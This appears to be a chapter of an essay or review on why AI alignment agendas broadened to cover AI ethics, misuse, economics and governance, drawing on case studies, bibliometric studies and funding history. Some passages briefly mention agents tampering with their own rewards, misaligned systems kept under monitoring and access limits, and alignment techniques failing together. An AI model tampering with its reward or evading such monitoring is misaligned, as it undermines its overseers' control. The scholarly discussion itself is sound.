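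AI-ethics researchers may be the reason the surveys grew in scope. On this explanation, they objected that safety researchers looked for the causes of harm in the AI system itself, and alignment authors responded by taking up the problems that AI ethics had been working on. If so, the criticism should be older than the broad surveys, and its influence should be visible in whom the surveys cite, who wrote them and what methods they recommend.

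### Real failures and the 2016 categories

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared the 2016 agenda with real failures of AI systems. They put the paper online around the turn of 2024 but probably wrote it around 2020, since they describe it as a workshop paper and its newest references are from that year. If so, their criticism is older than ChatGPT and all the surveys of 2023 and 2024.

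They took three of the five problems in the 2016 agenda. For each, they found a real system that fitted the description and asked what had gone wrong that the description left out.

Raji and Dobbe illustrated the problem of safe exploration with two fatal car crashes. The Uber crash that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had discussed happened on a test drive in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The other happened in May 2016, when a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida. Reporters concentrated on what the software had missed. Uber's had not identified a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and Tesla's had not distinguished the white side of the truck from the sky. Raji and Dobbe thought the real problem was that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads. They argued that the software was bound to fail sometimes, so people's lives depended on the safeguards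 around it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined those safeguards. Uber had a human operator in the car, but the operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' conduct and warn them, but rarely did. According to Raji and Dobbe, the NTSB blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". That finding is compatible with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's emphasis on commercial pressure, and neither cause has much to do with how the car learned to drive.

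The Tesla gave no warning and didn't brake. The driver could have overridden it, a safeguard that safety researchers call safe interruptibility, but he did nothing. The NTSB named overreliance on automation among the key causes. Autopilot monitored drivers' attention through their use of the steering wheel, and the investigators found this inadequate.

Under negative side effects, Raji and Dobbe discuss harms that a company may know about and accept. For example, Netflix exposed private records in a prize competition to improve its recommendations, and customers brought a class action. American law protects video records unusually well, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have backed down without the threat of a lawsuit. They also point to harms that occur before anyone uses a system, such as companies paying people poorly to label disturbing material and collecting millions of faces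 to train face recognition.

Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is IBM Watson's Oncology Expert Advisor, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so Watson relied on medical guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. It also adapted slowly. After a breakthrough cancer drug in 2018, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines based on a trial with 55 patients, only four of whom had that disease. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe write that the programme shut down as a result, before any doctor trusted it enough to use it on real patients. The drug can't have been the reason for the shutdown, since the article they cite for it appeared in 2017.

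They drew three conclusions. Researchers should study the mistakes people make in building, testing and maintaining systems, as well as flaws in the theoretical design. They should derive their list of safety problems from real cases and keep checking it against new ones. They should also consider everyone a system affects, and give those people meaningful ways to dissent, instead of asking only whether the system does what its designer intended.

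The cases show that the 2016 categories are incomplete but don't refute them. Confusing a white truck with the sky looks like a failure of robustness to unfamiliar conditions, which is one of the two problems Raji and Dobbe did not examine. A better vision system would probably have prevented the crash. But no category in the 2016 agenda covers a manager who never checks on the operators, or a driver who trusts the car too much. The Watson case is weaker, because Raji and Dobbe report no injured patient, and a hospital that abandons a disappointing product has arguably done the safe thing. Raji and Dobbe also chose cases to fit the categories, so the sample can't show how often organisations are to blame.

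### DeepMind's taxonomy of harms

An author can fill gaps in a list of categories by adding more, and DeepMind soon published a long list to choose from. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas. They worked from autumn 2020 to summer 2021 and drew on research in AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies, along with news reports and analyses by civil society organisations. The 23 authors included Abeba Birhane, whose work Raji and Dobbe cite, and Zac Kenton, whose narrow alignment agenda had come out in March 2021.

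Weidinger and colleagues consider where each risk originates, because that may suggest a remedy. A model can reveal someone's private data because the data was in its training text, so developers can remove it before training. They can also use training methods that protect privacy, or restrict who may use the model. Weidinger and colleagues warn that a remedy for one harm can make another worse. For instance, measures against toxic language can make a model perform worse for some social groups.

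They left out risks that depended on abilities several years away, referring readers to the safety literature for some of those. They also left out most harms from building the models, including annotators' working conditions, which Raji and Dobbe had stressed.

Most of what remained has a counterpart in the agenda of 2024:

| Area in the 2021 taxonomy | Closest headings in the 2024 agenda |
|---|---|
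| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Harms of representation and other biases; inconsistent performance |
| Private and sensitive information | Contextual privacy |
| False or misleading answers | Overreliance, in part |
| Malicious uses | Misinformation; cybersecurity; surveillance and censorship; warfare |
| Harms from conversation with a human-like system | Overreliance; manipulation |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Effects on the workforce and on inequality; global economic development |

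The resemblance doesn't prove that Anwar and colleagues copied the list. Brundage and colleagues had described most of the malicious uses in 2018, and the 2024 agenda has no heading for environmental harm. But the taxonomy was well known. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from published classifications, based its initial categories on the taxonomy, partly because the taxonomy and its related papers were among the most cited in the review.

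Weidinger also led *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), which divides testing for such harms into three layers. Capability evaluation tests the system by itself, for instance for false answers. Human-interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use the system, such as whether they believe those answers. Systemic-impact evaluation looks for effects on society, the economy and the environment. Some of these effects appear only at scale, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which summarises the framework, gives political polarisation and changes in public trust in the media as examples. A test at one layer can give early warning of problems at the next. For example, a system that works worse for some groups of users may later affect those groups differently across society.

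The framework draws openly on AI-ethics research, including work by Raji. Anwar and colleagues in turn cite Weidinger's 2023 work when they define safety as depending on how people deploy and use a system as well as on its technical properties. This is fairly good evidence that ideas from AI ethics reached the 2024 agenda.

Safety engineering is another possible cause. Raji and Dobbe cite Nancy Leveson for the definition, and she applies systems thinking to engineering safety. Safety engineers had long studied organisations as well as broken parts, and Dobbe has written about applying their methods to AI. Raji and Dobbe's explanation of the Uber crash could have come from either safety engineering or AI ethics.

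AI-ethics research could also help keep an alignment agenda narrow, as it did in 2021, when Kenton and colleagues left the social effects of language models to others.

### The dispute of 2023

The two communities also argued in public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, published a critical reply. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls this general complaint the "distraction argument". On this view, a focus on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from harms already happening, mostly to marginalised people, who then have to wait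 for justice until someone has dealt with the speculative risks.

Prominent people concerned about AI's threat to humanity did little to reassure the AI-ethics community. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes two interviews from that year. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that he considered discrimination by machines a less serious threat to humanity than machines replacing us as the leading intelligence.

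Roytburg and Miller also describe the "scoping argument", a complaint from engineers that AI ethics' calls for justice or inclusion can be too general for them to know what to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller think the communities still have much in common, and cite broad support for the proposed 2023 pause as evidence. That reading seems generous, given the reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" group.

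The dispute was mostly about which dangers to prioritise. An alignment author could respond to it by adding chapters on present harms while keeping everything on catastrophes, and the 2024 agenda covers both. In their introduction, Anwar and colleagues cite a 2023 statement from FAccT, one of the main AI-ethics conferences, beside the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction, as signs that academics recognise the safety and alignment of language models as an unsolved challenge. They don't mention the dispute there, or when they explain that they wrote the agenda because of rapid progress, missing technical tools and weak social institutions.

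### Who wrote the 2024 agenda

The September 2024 version of the agenda has 42 authors. Apart from Anwar, 14 made major contributions and 16 were advisers. The advisers include the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the lawyer Lilian Edwards, and the researchers Alan Chan and Markus Anderljung of the Center for the Governance of AI. The economist Anton Korinek was a major contributor, which probably explains the section on economic disruption better than anyone's criticism of AI safety does.

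None of the 42 wrote "Stochastic Parrots" or the paper by Raji and Dobbe, and only Kasirzadeh had worked on the 2021 taxonomy. Most of the specialists from outside machine learning were therefore not the critics, who must have influenced the agenda largely through their publications. An author list also doesn't show how much an adviser contributed.

The connection is much closer in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). Eleven of the taxonomy's 23 authors worked on it, together with safety researchers such as Victoria Krakovna. Gabriel and colleagues included chapters on alignment and safety alongside chapters on fair access and environmental impact, whereas in 2021 DeepMind had covered alignment and social harms in separate documents. It is the best example of researchers on social harms broadening a work that also covers alignment, but most of these researchers were employees of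 an AI developer or its parent company, and few could be called outside critics.

### How far the two fields have mixed

According to Silva and Oduro, Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community". Its members share methods, vocabulary, funding sources and a concern with catastrophic risk, and it grew up mainly outside universities. Such a group would probably be slow to take up problems from other fields. Several recent studies have tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are.

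Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics, and studied the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of them. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

This figure is hard to interpret because 51% of the authors in the network count as "mixed". Using a few keywords from the other field is enough to make an author mixed, so this number exaggerates real crossover, but it doesn't suggest two completely separate groups either. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the fields are connected largely through a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 53%, so most of the effect comes from the shape of the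 network. Their result on distance is firmer, though the gap is moderate. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

Other studies compare what the two fields write about. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers and sorted them into eight types of risk. Their search ended in November 2023, as the first broad alignment surveys were coming out. The most common type was noise and outliers in data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which covers agents tampering with their own rewards and includes the papers that directly discuss extinction. They conclude that AI safety was more practical and varied than its association with existential risk suggests. But the eight types include neither discrimination nor job loss. Safety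 researchers could evidently work on present systems without working on the subjects of AI ethics, although search terms such as "robust" will have favoured technical papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later compared the two fields directly in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI-ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, all from before mid-July 2025. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both. About 40% of safety papers referred to AI ethics at least once, while 25% of ethics papers referred to AI safety. This is consistent with safety researchers borrowing from ethics.

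Most of these references were made in passing. Only 2.1% of the safety papers both engaged with the ideas of AI ethics and connected them with safety, and the figure for ethics papers was 1.2%. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class 95.4% of all the papers as "disengaged", a label that sounds more hostile than it is, since someone who writes about noisy data has little reason to discuss the other field. They also set aside "sociotechnical AI safety", which might have been the best place to look for borrowing. Kasirzadeh has done more to connect the two fields than most of the people she studies, having also worked on the 2021 taxonomy and the 2024 agenda.

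Their comparison suggests that topics spread between the two fields more easily than methods. Both fields now study misuse, human values and the lack of good governance, and ethics has taken some topics from safety, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. But safety research still makes almost no use of participatory methods, in which the people affected by a system help to shape it or the research on it. Weidinger and colleagues had called for such methods in 2021, and Raji and Dobbe had wanted affected people to have a say in what counts as safe.

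Silva and Oduro give figures for several other methods. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract, and identified 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics. A paper could use more than one of the methods below.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
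| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Ethics researchers also rarely used the last four, but they used them roughly six to twelve times as often as safety researchers did. One reason may be that bias is fairly easy to turn into a benchmark, which fits the way machine-learning researchers work. Talking to nurses and patients takes longer, and a researcher who really lets them participate has to give up some control over the result.

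Conference papers on safety also seldom mentioned harm to people or social groups. About 10.6% of their abstracts did so from 2020 to 2022 and 11.3% from 2023 to 2025, although the number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The share hardly changed while the surveys were adding chapters on society.

Silva and Oduro's definitions account for some of this. They count a paper on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a problem of frontier safety, meaning the safety of the most capable systems. A safety researcher's paper on social bias could therefore be counted as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this difficulty, and they also checked the vocabulary that papers used, regardless of field. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the rest studied harm from safety measures,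 such as toxicity filters and alignment training that disadvantage speakers of African American English. Such unintended harm would count as an accident under the 2016 definition, so safety researchers could have treated the problem as theirs without widening their field.

The subjects that most clearly belong to AI ethics, such as bias and privacy, also got far less space in the 2024 agenda than misuse, economic disruption and governance. Ethics researchers had written about surveillance, labour and regulation too, so their work may have influenced parts of those longer sections.

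## Government demand and research funding as causes

In 2023, governments began asking AI safety researchers for advice and paying for some of their work. Either might explain why alignment surveys grew to cover misuse, economics and governance. Officials needed advice on these subjects, and grant-makers may have been willing to pay for research on them. If official demand was the cause, the governance chapters should have come after governments became interested. If funding was the cause, grants for these subjects should have been scarce in 2016, when Amodei and colleagues wrote only about accidents, and more plentiful shortly before the broad surveys appeared.

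### A year of government activity

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House about the safety of their models. The same month, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Security Council that failing to act on AI's risks would mean neglecting a duty to present and future generations. Ji and colleagues cite both events, as well as an exercise at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, where participants tried to make models from nine companies misbehave. Four American public institutions, including the White House, were partners in the exercise.

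On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. On 1 and 2 November, Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Around the same time, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Anwar and colleagues report that Japan and Singapore were also setting up institutes by early 2024.

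### A governance section older than the summit

The first version of the survey by Ji and colleagues is dated 30 October 2023, the day of the executive order and two days before the summit. The introduction describes as the "latest news" that Britain will host the summit to assess the risks of AI and explore how countries could reduce them together.

That version already had a governance section of about five pages, roughly as long as the one in the February 2024 revision. It covered governments, companies, outside auditors, international governance and open-source models. The summit, the executive order and the safety institutes therefore can't have prompted the section.

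Earlier government activity might have influenced the survey by Ji and colleagues. Besides the July commitments and Guterres's speech, they cite the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, and a framework for an American law by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley. A survey with 25 authors and more than 50 pages of text takes months to write, so they were probably working on it while much of this was happening. They also knew that the summit was coming. Although the best-known events of 2023 came too late to be the cause, the general rise in official interest that year could have been.

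However, governments were interested in AI before 2023. Ji and colleagues list principles that the G20 and the OECD, two groups of mostly large or wealthy economies, adopted in 2019, and a global standard on AI ethics that UNESCO produced in 2021. Kenton and colleagues wrote their DeepMind agenda nearly two years after the OECD's principles and still left policy out. Alignment researchers evidently did not treat this earlier government interest as a reason to write about governance.

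Most of the authors worked at Peking University, but their two examples of the laws and regulations emerging around the world are the European act and the American framework. They seem to have been following an international debate in English more than responding to demand from their own government.

The best evidence that they wanted to be useful to policymakers is in their conclusion, which lists "Emphasis on Policy Relevance" among the traits the field should keep or develop. They argue that alignment research takes place among companies, governments and non-profits, and should meet the needs of those working on safety. They give three examples of research that would remove obstacles to governance: tests for extreme risks, technical means of monitoring the use of computing power, and ways for developers to make claims about their systems that outsiders can verify.

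All three needs come from papers by researchers, and Ji and colleagues don't mention any government that had asked for this work. Their governance section also relies on researchers, for instance on Anderljung and colleagues for what governments should do, who had published a proposal for regulating the most advanced models that July. Official interest may have had an indirect effect by encouraging governance specialists to write papers that a survey then had to cover. But specialists had been making such proposals for years, and it is hard to say how many of the 2023 papers would have appeared without it.

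A simpler explanation for at least part of the governance section is that two of the survey's authors, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, specialise in governance. The October version lists them as independent, but both have worked at Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation concerned with AI safety and governance, which Tse founded. It is not clear from the survey which pages they wrote, but a group that includes two governance specialists is likely to produce a governance section whether or not a summit is approaching.

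### Governments in the 2024 agenda

The timing makes official demand a more plausible cause of the agenda by Anwar and colleagues, who published the first version five months after the summit. They say in their opening paragraph that companies, governments and academics all recognise the safety and alignment of language models as an unsolved challenge. For governments, they cite the American executive order, a statement by the British prime minister's office from the week before the summit, and an interim report by the UN's advisory board on AI. They return to the American, British and UN positions near the end, where they relate their work to earlier writing on the risks of AI.

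Government action also gave the surveys more to cover. They treat the US executive order on AI as early evidence that the United States might regulate AI actively, and the new safety institutes as a possible place for countries to cooperate. By their own account, their discussion of governance leans towards the United States, Europe and China, which is roughly where most of the policy activity was.

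None of this shows that governments caused Anwar and colleagues to include the subject. Authors can cite a president and a prime minister to persuade sceptical readers that a problem is serious, whatever their reason for choosing the problem. Anwar and colleagues wrote mainly for junior machine-learning researchers. They do want academics to be able to advise policymakers, and they regret that disagreement about the risks of AI prevents academics from speaking "with one voice". One of their research questions is how governments could support the technical work that regulators need. But they don't report that an official requested the agenda or commented on it.

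Anwar and colleagues give a motive that has little to do with governments. They wrote partly to show that safety and alignment had many problems that academics could work on. After the success of large language models, many academics had come to believe that important machine learning research needed more money and computing power than a university could afford, and the paper was meant to rebut this view. Anwar and colleagues also criticise the public agendas of leading AI companies for concentrating on the research each company favours, and contrast these with their own varied group of academic authors.

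The wish to encourage academics is a plausible reason for a wide scope. A university researcher with a small budget can study who should be liable for a chatbot's mistakes, or how nurses use its answers, without training a model. But Anwar and colleagues don't make this argument, and 13 of their 18 challenges are technical. Many of the technical questions also suit a small budget, so this motive alone would not have required chapters on economics and governance.

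### Money for a wide field in 2015

The acknowledgements of the 2016 agenda mention one research grant. Paul Christiano worked on the agenda as part of a programme run by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that later organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The programme began after a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, when Elon Musk promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute published the broad research priorities by Russell and colleagues alongside its call for proposals.

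In its 2015 grant round, the Future of Life Institute wanted to fund research on AI systems that do what people want and benefit society. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the institute called this goal "a significant expansion in the definition of the field" of AI research. Elon Musk's donation could cover about $6 million of proposals in the round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought too many good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

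Nearly 300 applicants competed, and the winners were 37 teams working on computer science, law, policy, economics and other subjects, as the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes. The awards came to about $7 million. Several went to work that the 2016 agenda would leave to others:

| Recipient | Subject | Purpose of the award |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Asaro | Law | To work out who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm |
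| Michael Webb | Economics | To find good tax and subsidy policies for an increasingly automated economy |
| Heather Roff | Weapons | To study how people can keep meaningful control of AI-driven weapons |
| Moshe Vardi | Employment | To hold a meeting on AI and the future of work |
| Nick Bostrom | Policy | To set up a research centre at Oxford and Cambridge |

Bostrom's centre received $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the total. Vardi received $69,000 for a one-day summit, which he planned to hold in Washington so that policymakers and the heads of funding agencies could attend.

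The abstracts in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* show that some projects took economics seriously. In the abstract on tax policy, technological progress depends on people's effort, which taxes reduce. But as machines take over more work, more people may need support, which means higher taxes on those who still produce something. Progress could therefore force a government to discourage further progress. The project aimed to find the path of taxes and subsidies that would make people best off during this change. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues reduced this area to a single question about economic and social consequences.

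Another project concerned what happens when AI systems owned by many companies, people and governments interact. Its proposed method was mechanism design, a branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that selfish participants have reason to behave well. Critch and Krueger emphasized the same situation five years later, and the project already had funding before the 2016 agenda existed.

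The programme also paid for research much closer to the five problems of 2016. One team wanted learning algorithms that would keep working when conditions changed and detect when their own assumptions had failed. Another wanted to give planning systems social norms so that they would avoid harmful side effects. Christiano proposed a system that acts as its human operator would have chosen to act if involved. The aim was to keep some of the safety of human control without asking a person about every decision.

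The 2016 agenda had six authors, at least three of whom had some part in this programme. Besides Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt received $88,050 to run a summer programme on rationality and cognition, and Dario Amodei, as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, helped one of its staff review the first round of applications. The agenda's acknowledgements also thank Daniel Dewey, who did much of the work of running the competition, and Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. These people knew that someone would pay for research on law, jobs and weapons under the heading of beneficial AI, but the agenda, written a year later, was still narrow.

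This is strong evidence against the simple funding explanation, that authors widened the subject once there was money for a wider one. It also suggests that researchers could influence funders. The Future of Life Institute says that Musk decided in 2015 to pay for the programme, which funded broad research, after seeing how many leading AI researchers had signed its similarly broad open letter.

### Whether a funder wanted the 2016 agenda to be narrow

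Funding might still have influenced the 2016 agenda in the opposite direction. Open Philanthropy named both deliberate misuse and catastrophic accidents as risks from AI, and it welcomed the variety of the funded projects. It thought the field was too young for anyone to be confident about which research would matter. But it listed the directions it found most promising, "though with low confidence": transparency, robustness when a system's context changes, systems that know how uncertain they are, and forecasting.

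Two of those four are close to what the 2016 agenda calls distributional shift, and transparency is one of the six themes it mentions in a line each. Nothing on Open Philanthropy's list concerns misuse, fairness or law. A suspicious reader could conclude that Amodei and his colleagues wrote what a rich grant-maker wanted to fund.

I would be wary of that reading, if only because Amodei was the grant-maker's adviser, and his interests may have shaped the list. He had worked on speech recognition, and the 2016 agenda mentions that some of its authors had seen speech systems make confident mistakes on noisy recordings. Three of its authors worked at Google, so their salaries didn't depend on a grant. The acknowledgements thank the Google Brain team for a supportive environment and for encouraging publication, which shows only that their employer didn't object.

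In its account, Open Philanthropy thought that deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, was somewhat under-represented among the 2015 winners. Some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn between rounds. The organisers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this was too little money to justify the trouble of applying. A year later, Amodei and colleagues addressed the researchers whom the programme had failed to attract in large numbers. Neither document connects the two events, but a connection would fit what Amodei and his co-authors said about wanting problems that other machine learning researchers would take seriously.

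Open Philanthropy also saw some risk that any work on AI safety would draw attention to the subject and so lead to counterproductive regulation, although it expected its grant to reduce that risk on balance. There is no sign that this worry affected the 2016 agenda. But it shows that a funder of safety research in 2015 could see regulation partly as a danger, whereas the surveys of 2023 and 2024 mostly discuss how to make regulation work.

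### Public money for technical safety

Government funding in 2023 was narrower than the private funding of 2015. On 27 February, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's academic research, invited applications to its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) names Open Philanthropy and the private foundation Good Ventures as partners. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme, so not all of the money came from the government.

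The programme was for basic research on the design of safe systems. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* says that safety requires making systems robust to extreme events and monitoring them for unusual and unsafe behaviour. These requirements are close to two of the four headings that Hendrycks and colleagues used in 2021. In an announcement of a webinar for applicants, NSF (2023) said that undesirable behaviour included obvious blunders, such as crashes and wrong predictions, and silent failures, as when a system is unjustifiably confident in unfamiliar conditions or competently achieves an objective that nobody intended.

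Amodei and colleagues could have written that list in 2016. It clearly covers one of the medical chatbot's three harms, the invented dose. It doesn't obviously cover the fraudster's message, since the chatbot wrote what he asked for, and it doesn't cover the harm to the people who used to answer patients' questions.

NSF (2023) announced the first awards on 31 October, the day after Ji and colleagues dated their survey and the day before the summit opened. Eleven projects shared $10.9 million. The idea of safety had changed little since 2016. The examples that ExecutiveGov gives are all technical, including safety-aware learning algorithms and methods for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The technology had changed, however, and an NSF statement added that the programme included generative AI, which writes text or makes images.

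The awards came too late to fund the October survey. The invitation was early enough for academics to notice, but anyone who used it as a guide to what funders wanted would have written about robustness and monitoring and left out governance. The second deadline, in January 2024, pointed academics to the same topics while Anwar and colleagues were preparing their agenda.

In May 2024, a month after Anwar and colleagues published the first version of their survey, the British government announced £8.5 million in grants for "systemic AI safety", which concerns protecting society from the effects of AI as people and institutions adopt it. The programme can't have led Anwar and colleagues to include misuse, economics and governance, though it may have helped other researchers continue working on these subjects.

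### What the acknowledgements can show

In their acknowledgements, Ji and colleagues thank people for feedback and figure design, and Anwar and colleagues thank people for feedback and help with formatting. Neither group names a funder there. The 2016 agenda mentions Christiano's grant but no conditions attached to it. There is no evidence in any of the three cases that a funder requested a subject, objected to one, or saw the contents list in advance.

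The later documents may still have had outside support, since most of the people who wrote them held university posts or were students, and someone paid for those positions. Anwar and colleagues cite a finding by Abdalla and Abdalla that a large majority of AI researchers have at some time received money from big technology companies, and they expect academics to become more dependent on that money as research on language models gets more expensive. They also warn that companies may lobby for rules that favour them, and they ask other researchers to investigate how corporate power affects academia and policy, which a technology company funding the agenda would probably not have requested.

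Grants could have affected the surveys more slowly, by paying for people to become specialists. Two advisers to the 2024 agenda came from the Center for the Governance of AI, which started at Bostrom's institute in Oxford a few years after he received the 2015 award for a policy centre. The institute had other sources of money, so that award can't be credited with the later centre, let alone with a survey chapter. But writing about governance requires colleagues who know the subject. There were few of them in 2016, and by 2023 funders had been supporting such people for eight years.

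## Where agendas since 2025 draw the line, and why

By 2025, the literature on AI misuse, economics and governance was large enough that leaving these subjects out of a work on AI safety needed a reason. Some authors gave one, while others argued that the field should cover every harm AI causes. Google DeepMind covered misuse but not structural risk.

### Depth, and what it leaves out

The simplest argument for a narrow scope is that it lets authors answer a hard question properly. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether different alignment techniques fail under the same conditions. It compares seven techniques, including training on human feedback, with seven conditions that might make them fail.

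Whether safety techniques fail together matters because developers increasingly combine several imperfect protections in the hope that one will hold when another fails, an approach called defence in depth. If a developer uses ten techniques, each with a one in ten chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single technique. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the seven techniques share many weaknesses, though with notable variation.

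To stay manageable, the comparison covers only training and design. It excludes safety tests, governance controls and methods for coping with unfamiliar conditions, and it leaves aside the sociotechnical side of safety "to keep the analysis focused". This seems fair, since adding liability law or outside audits would have required other expertise and probably a different idea of what counts as failure.

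But the restriction excludes approaches that may be especially valuable by Dung and Mai's own reasoning. A protection is especially valuable if it fails under different conditions from the others, and they say the approaches they left out are promising precisely because they differ so much from the seven. Their analysis can help a funder choose between two training methods, but not decide whether to pay for an eighth technique or for an inspector.

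Social conditions also matter to the first weakness listed, an unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", which is whatever developers must give up to make a system safe, often performance. A rule that nobody may build AI more capable than that of 2010 would prevent a catastrophe, but developers would have to give up so much that many would ignore it. How much a company will give up presumably depends on its rivals and regulators, so even a paper about techniques has to include some assumption about competition.

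### What a developer can fix

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind give different reasons for limiting their scope. They distinguish four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and cover only the first two. They leave out structural risks because these often need separate solutions and new norms or institutions, which they argue an AI developer can't easily provide. They leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI.

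The DeepMind paper also covers only severe harm, meaning incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity. Developers can respond to most other risks after something goes wrong, but the first case of severe harm may be a disaster. None of the medical chatbot's three harms would qualify, because one child's overdose and one stolen card number are too small and the lost jobs are structural. The 2016 agenda covered harms as small as a broken vase but almost no misuse, so the DeepMind paper considers a wider range of causes but only much larger harms.

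The way Shah and colleagues sort risks helps explain why misuse was easier to add than economics. They group risks by the kind of remedy, and several remedies work against both bad users and misaligned systems. For example, they propose monitoring a possibly misaligned AI system and limiting what it can access, as a company would with an employee it doesn't trust, and they include the same measures among their defences against misuse. A technical team can therefore take on misuse without learning a new discipline, which is not true of labour markets.

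The competence argument is a good one for a company's own plan, but a poor guide to what a whole field should study, since researchers elsewhere may know how to design the missing institutions. Shah and colleagues themselves call technical work only half of what is needed and say that governance should complement it, partly to keep competing companies from neglecting safety.

Shah and colleagues also define misuse from the developer's point of view, as a user causing harm against the developer's intent. A developer who builds a harmful system on purpose doesn't fit that definition, and if the system obeys, it isn't misaligned either. They acknowledge that their four areas are not exhaustive, but this is a large gap for anyone who worries about harm caused by governments or companies as well as by their customers.

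### A field defined by harm

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the widest boundary. On its "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. Work on bias, surveillance and economic harm therefore belongs to the field as much as work on terrorism and rogue AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundary matters because it affects what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult.

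Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but often act as if they held a narrower one. One narrower definition limits the field to catastrophes from future systems. Another treats it as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that finds hazards in systems such as aircraft and reduces the risk. They compare the three definitions by asking which best explains why the field's accepted research belongs together, and which would do most to reduce harm.

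On the first test, they point out that philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power has little in common with software that detects unusual inputs, apart from the aim of preventing harm. Restricting the field to future catastrophes would exclude much of its everyday research, which uses existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. Restricting the field to engineering would exclude the philosophy, along with governance proposals such as licences for models trained with a lot of computing power.

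For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. All three rank projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, but the second first discards projects that aren't about future catastrophes, and the third first discards projects that don't use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that discarding projects before comparing them is likely to make a community less effective.

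They also answer the argument from testability, which Amodei and colleagues used in 2016. They agree that technical work is much easier to do and assess on existing systems. But if only work on future catastrophes counts as safety research, a researcher who experiments on today's models must add an argument that the results will carry over to later ones. People who already worry about catastrophe will add it and others won't, so two teams could run similar experiments and only one would count. Testability is a reason to study present systems, but not a reason to favour accidents over bias or fraud.

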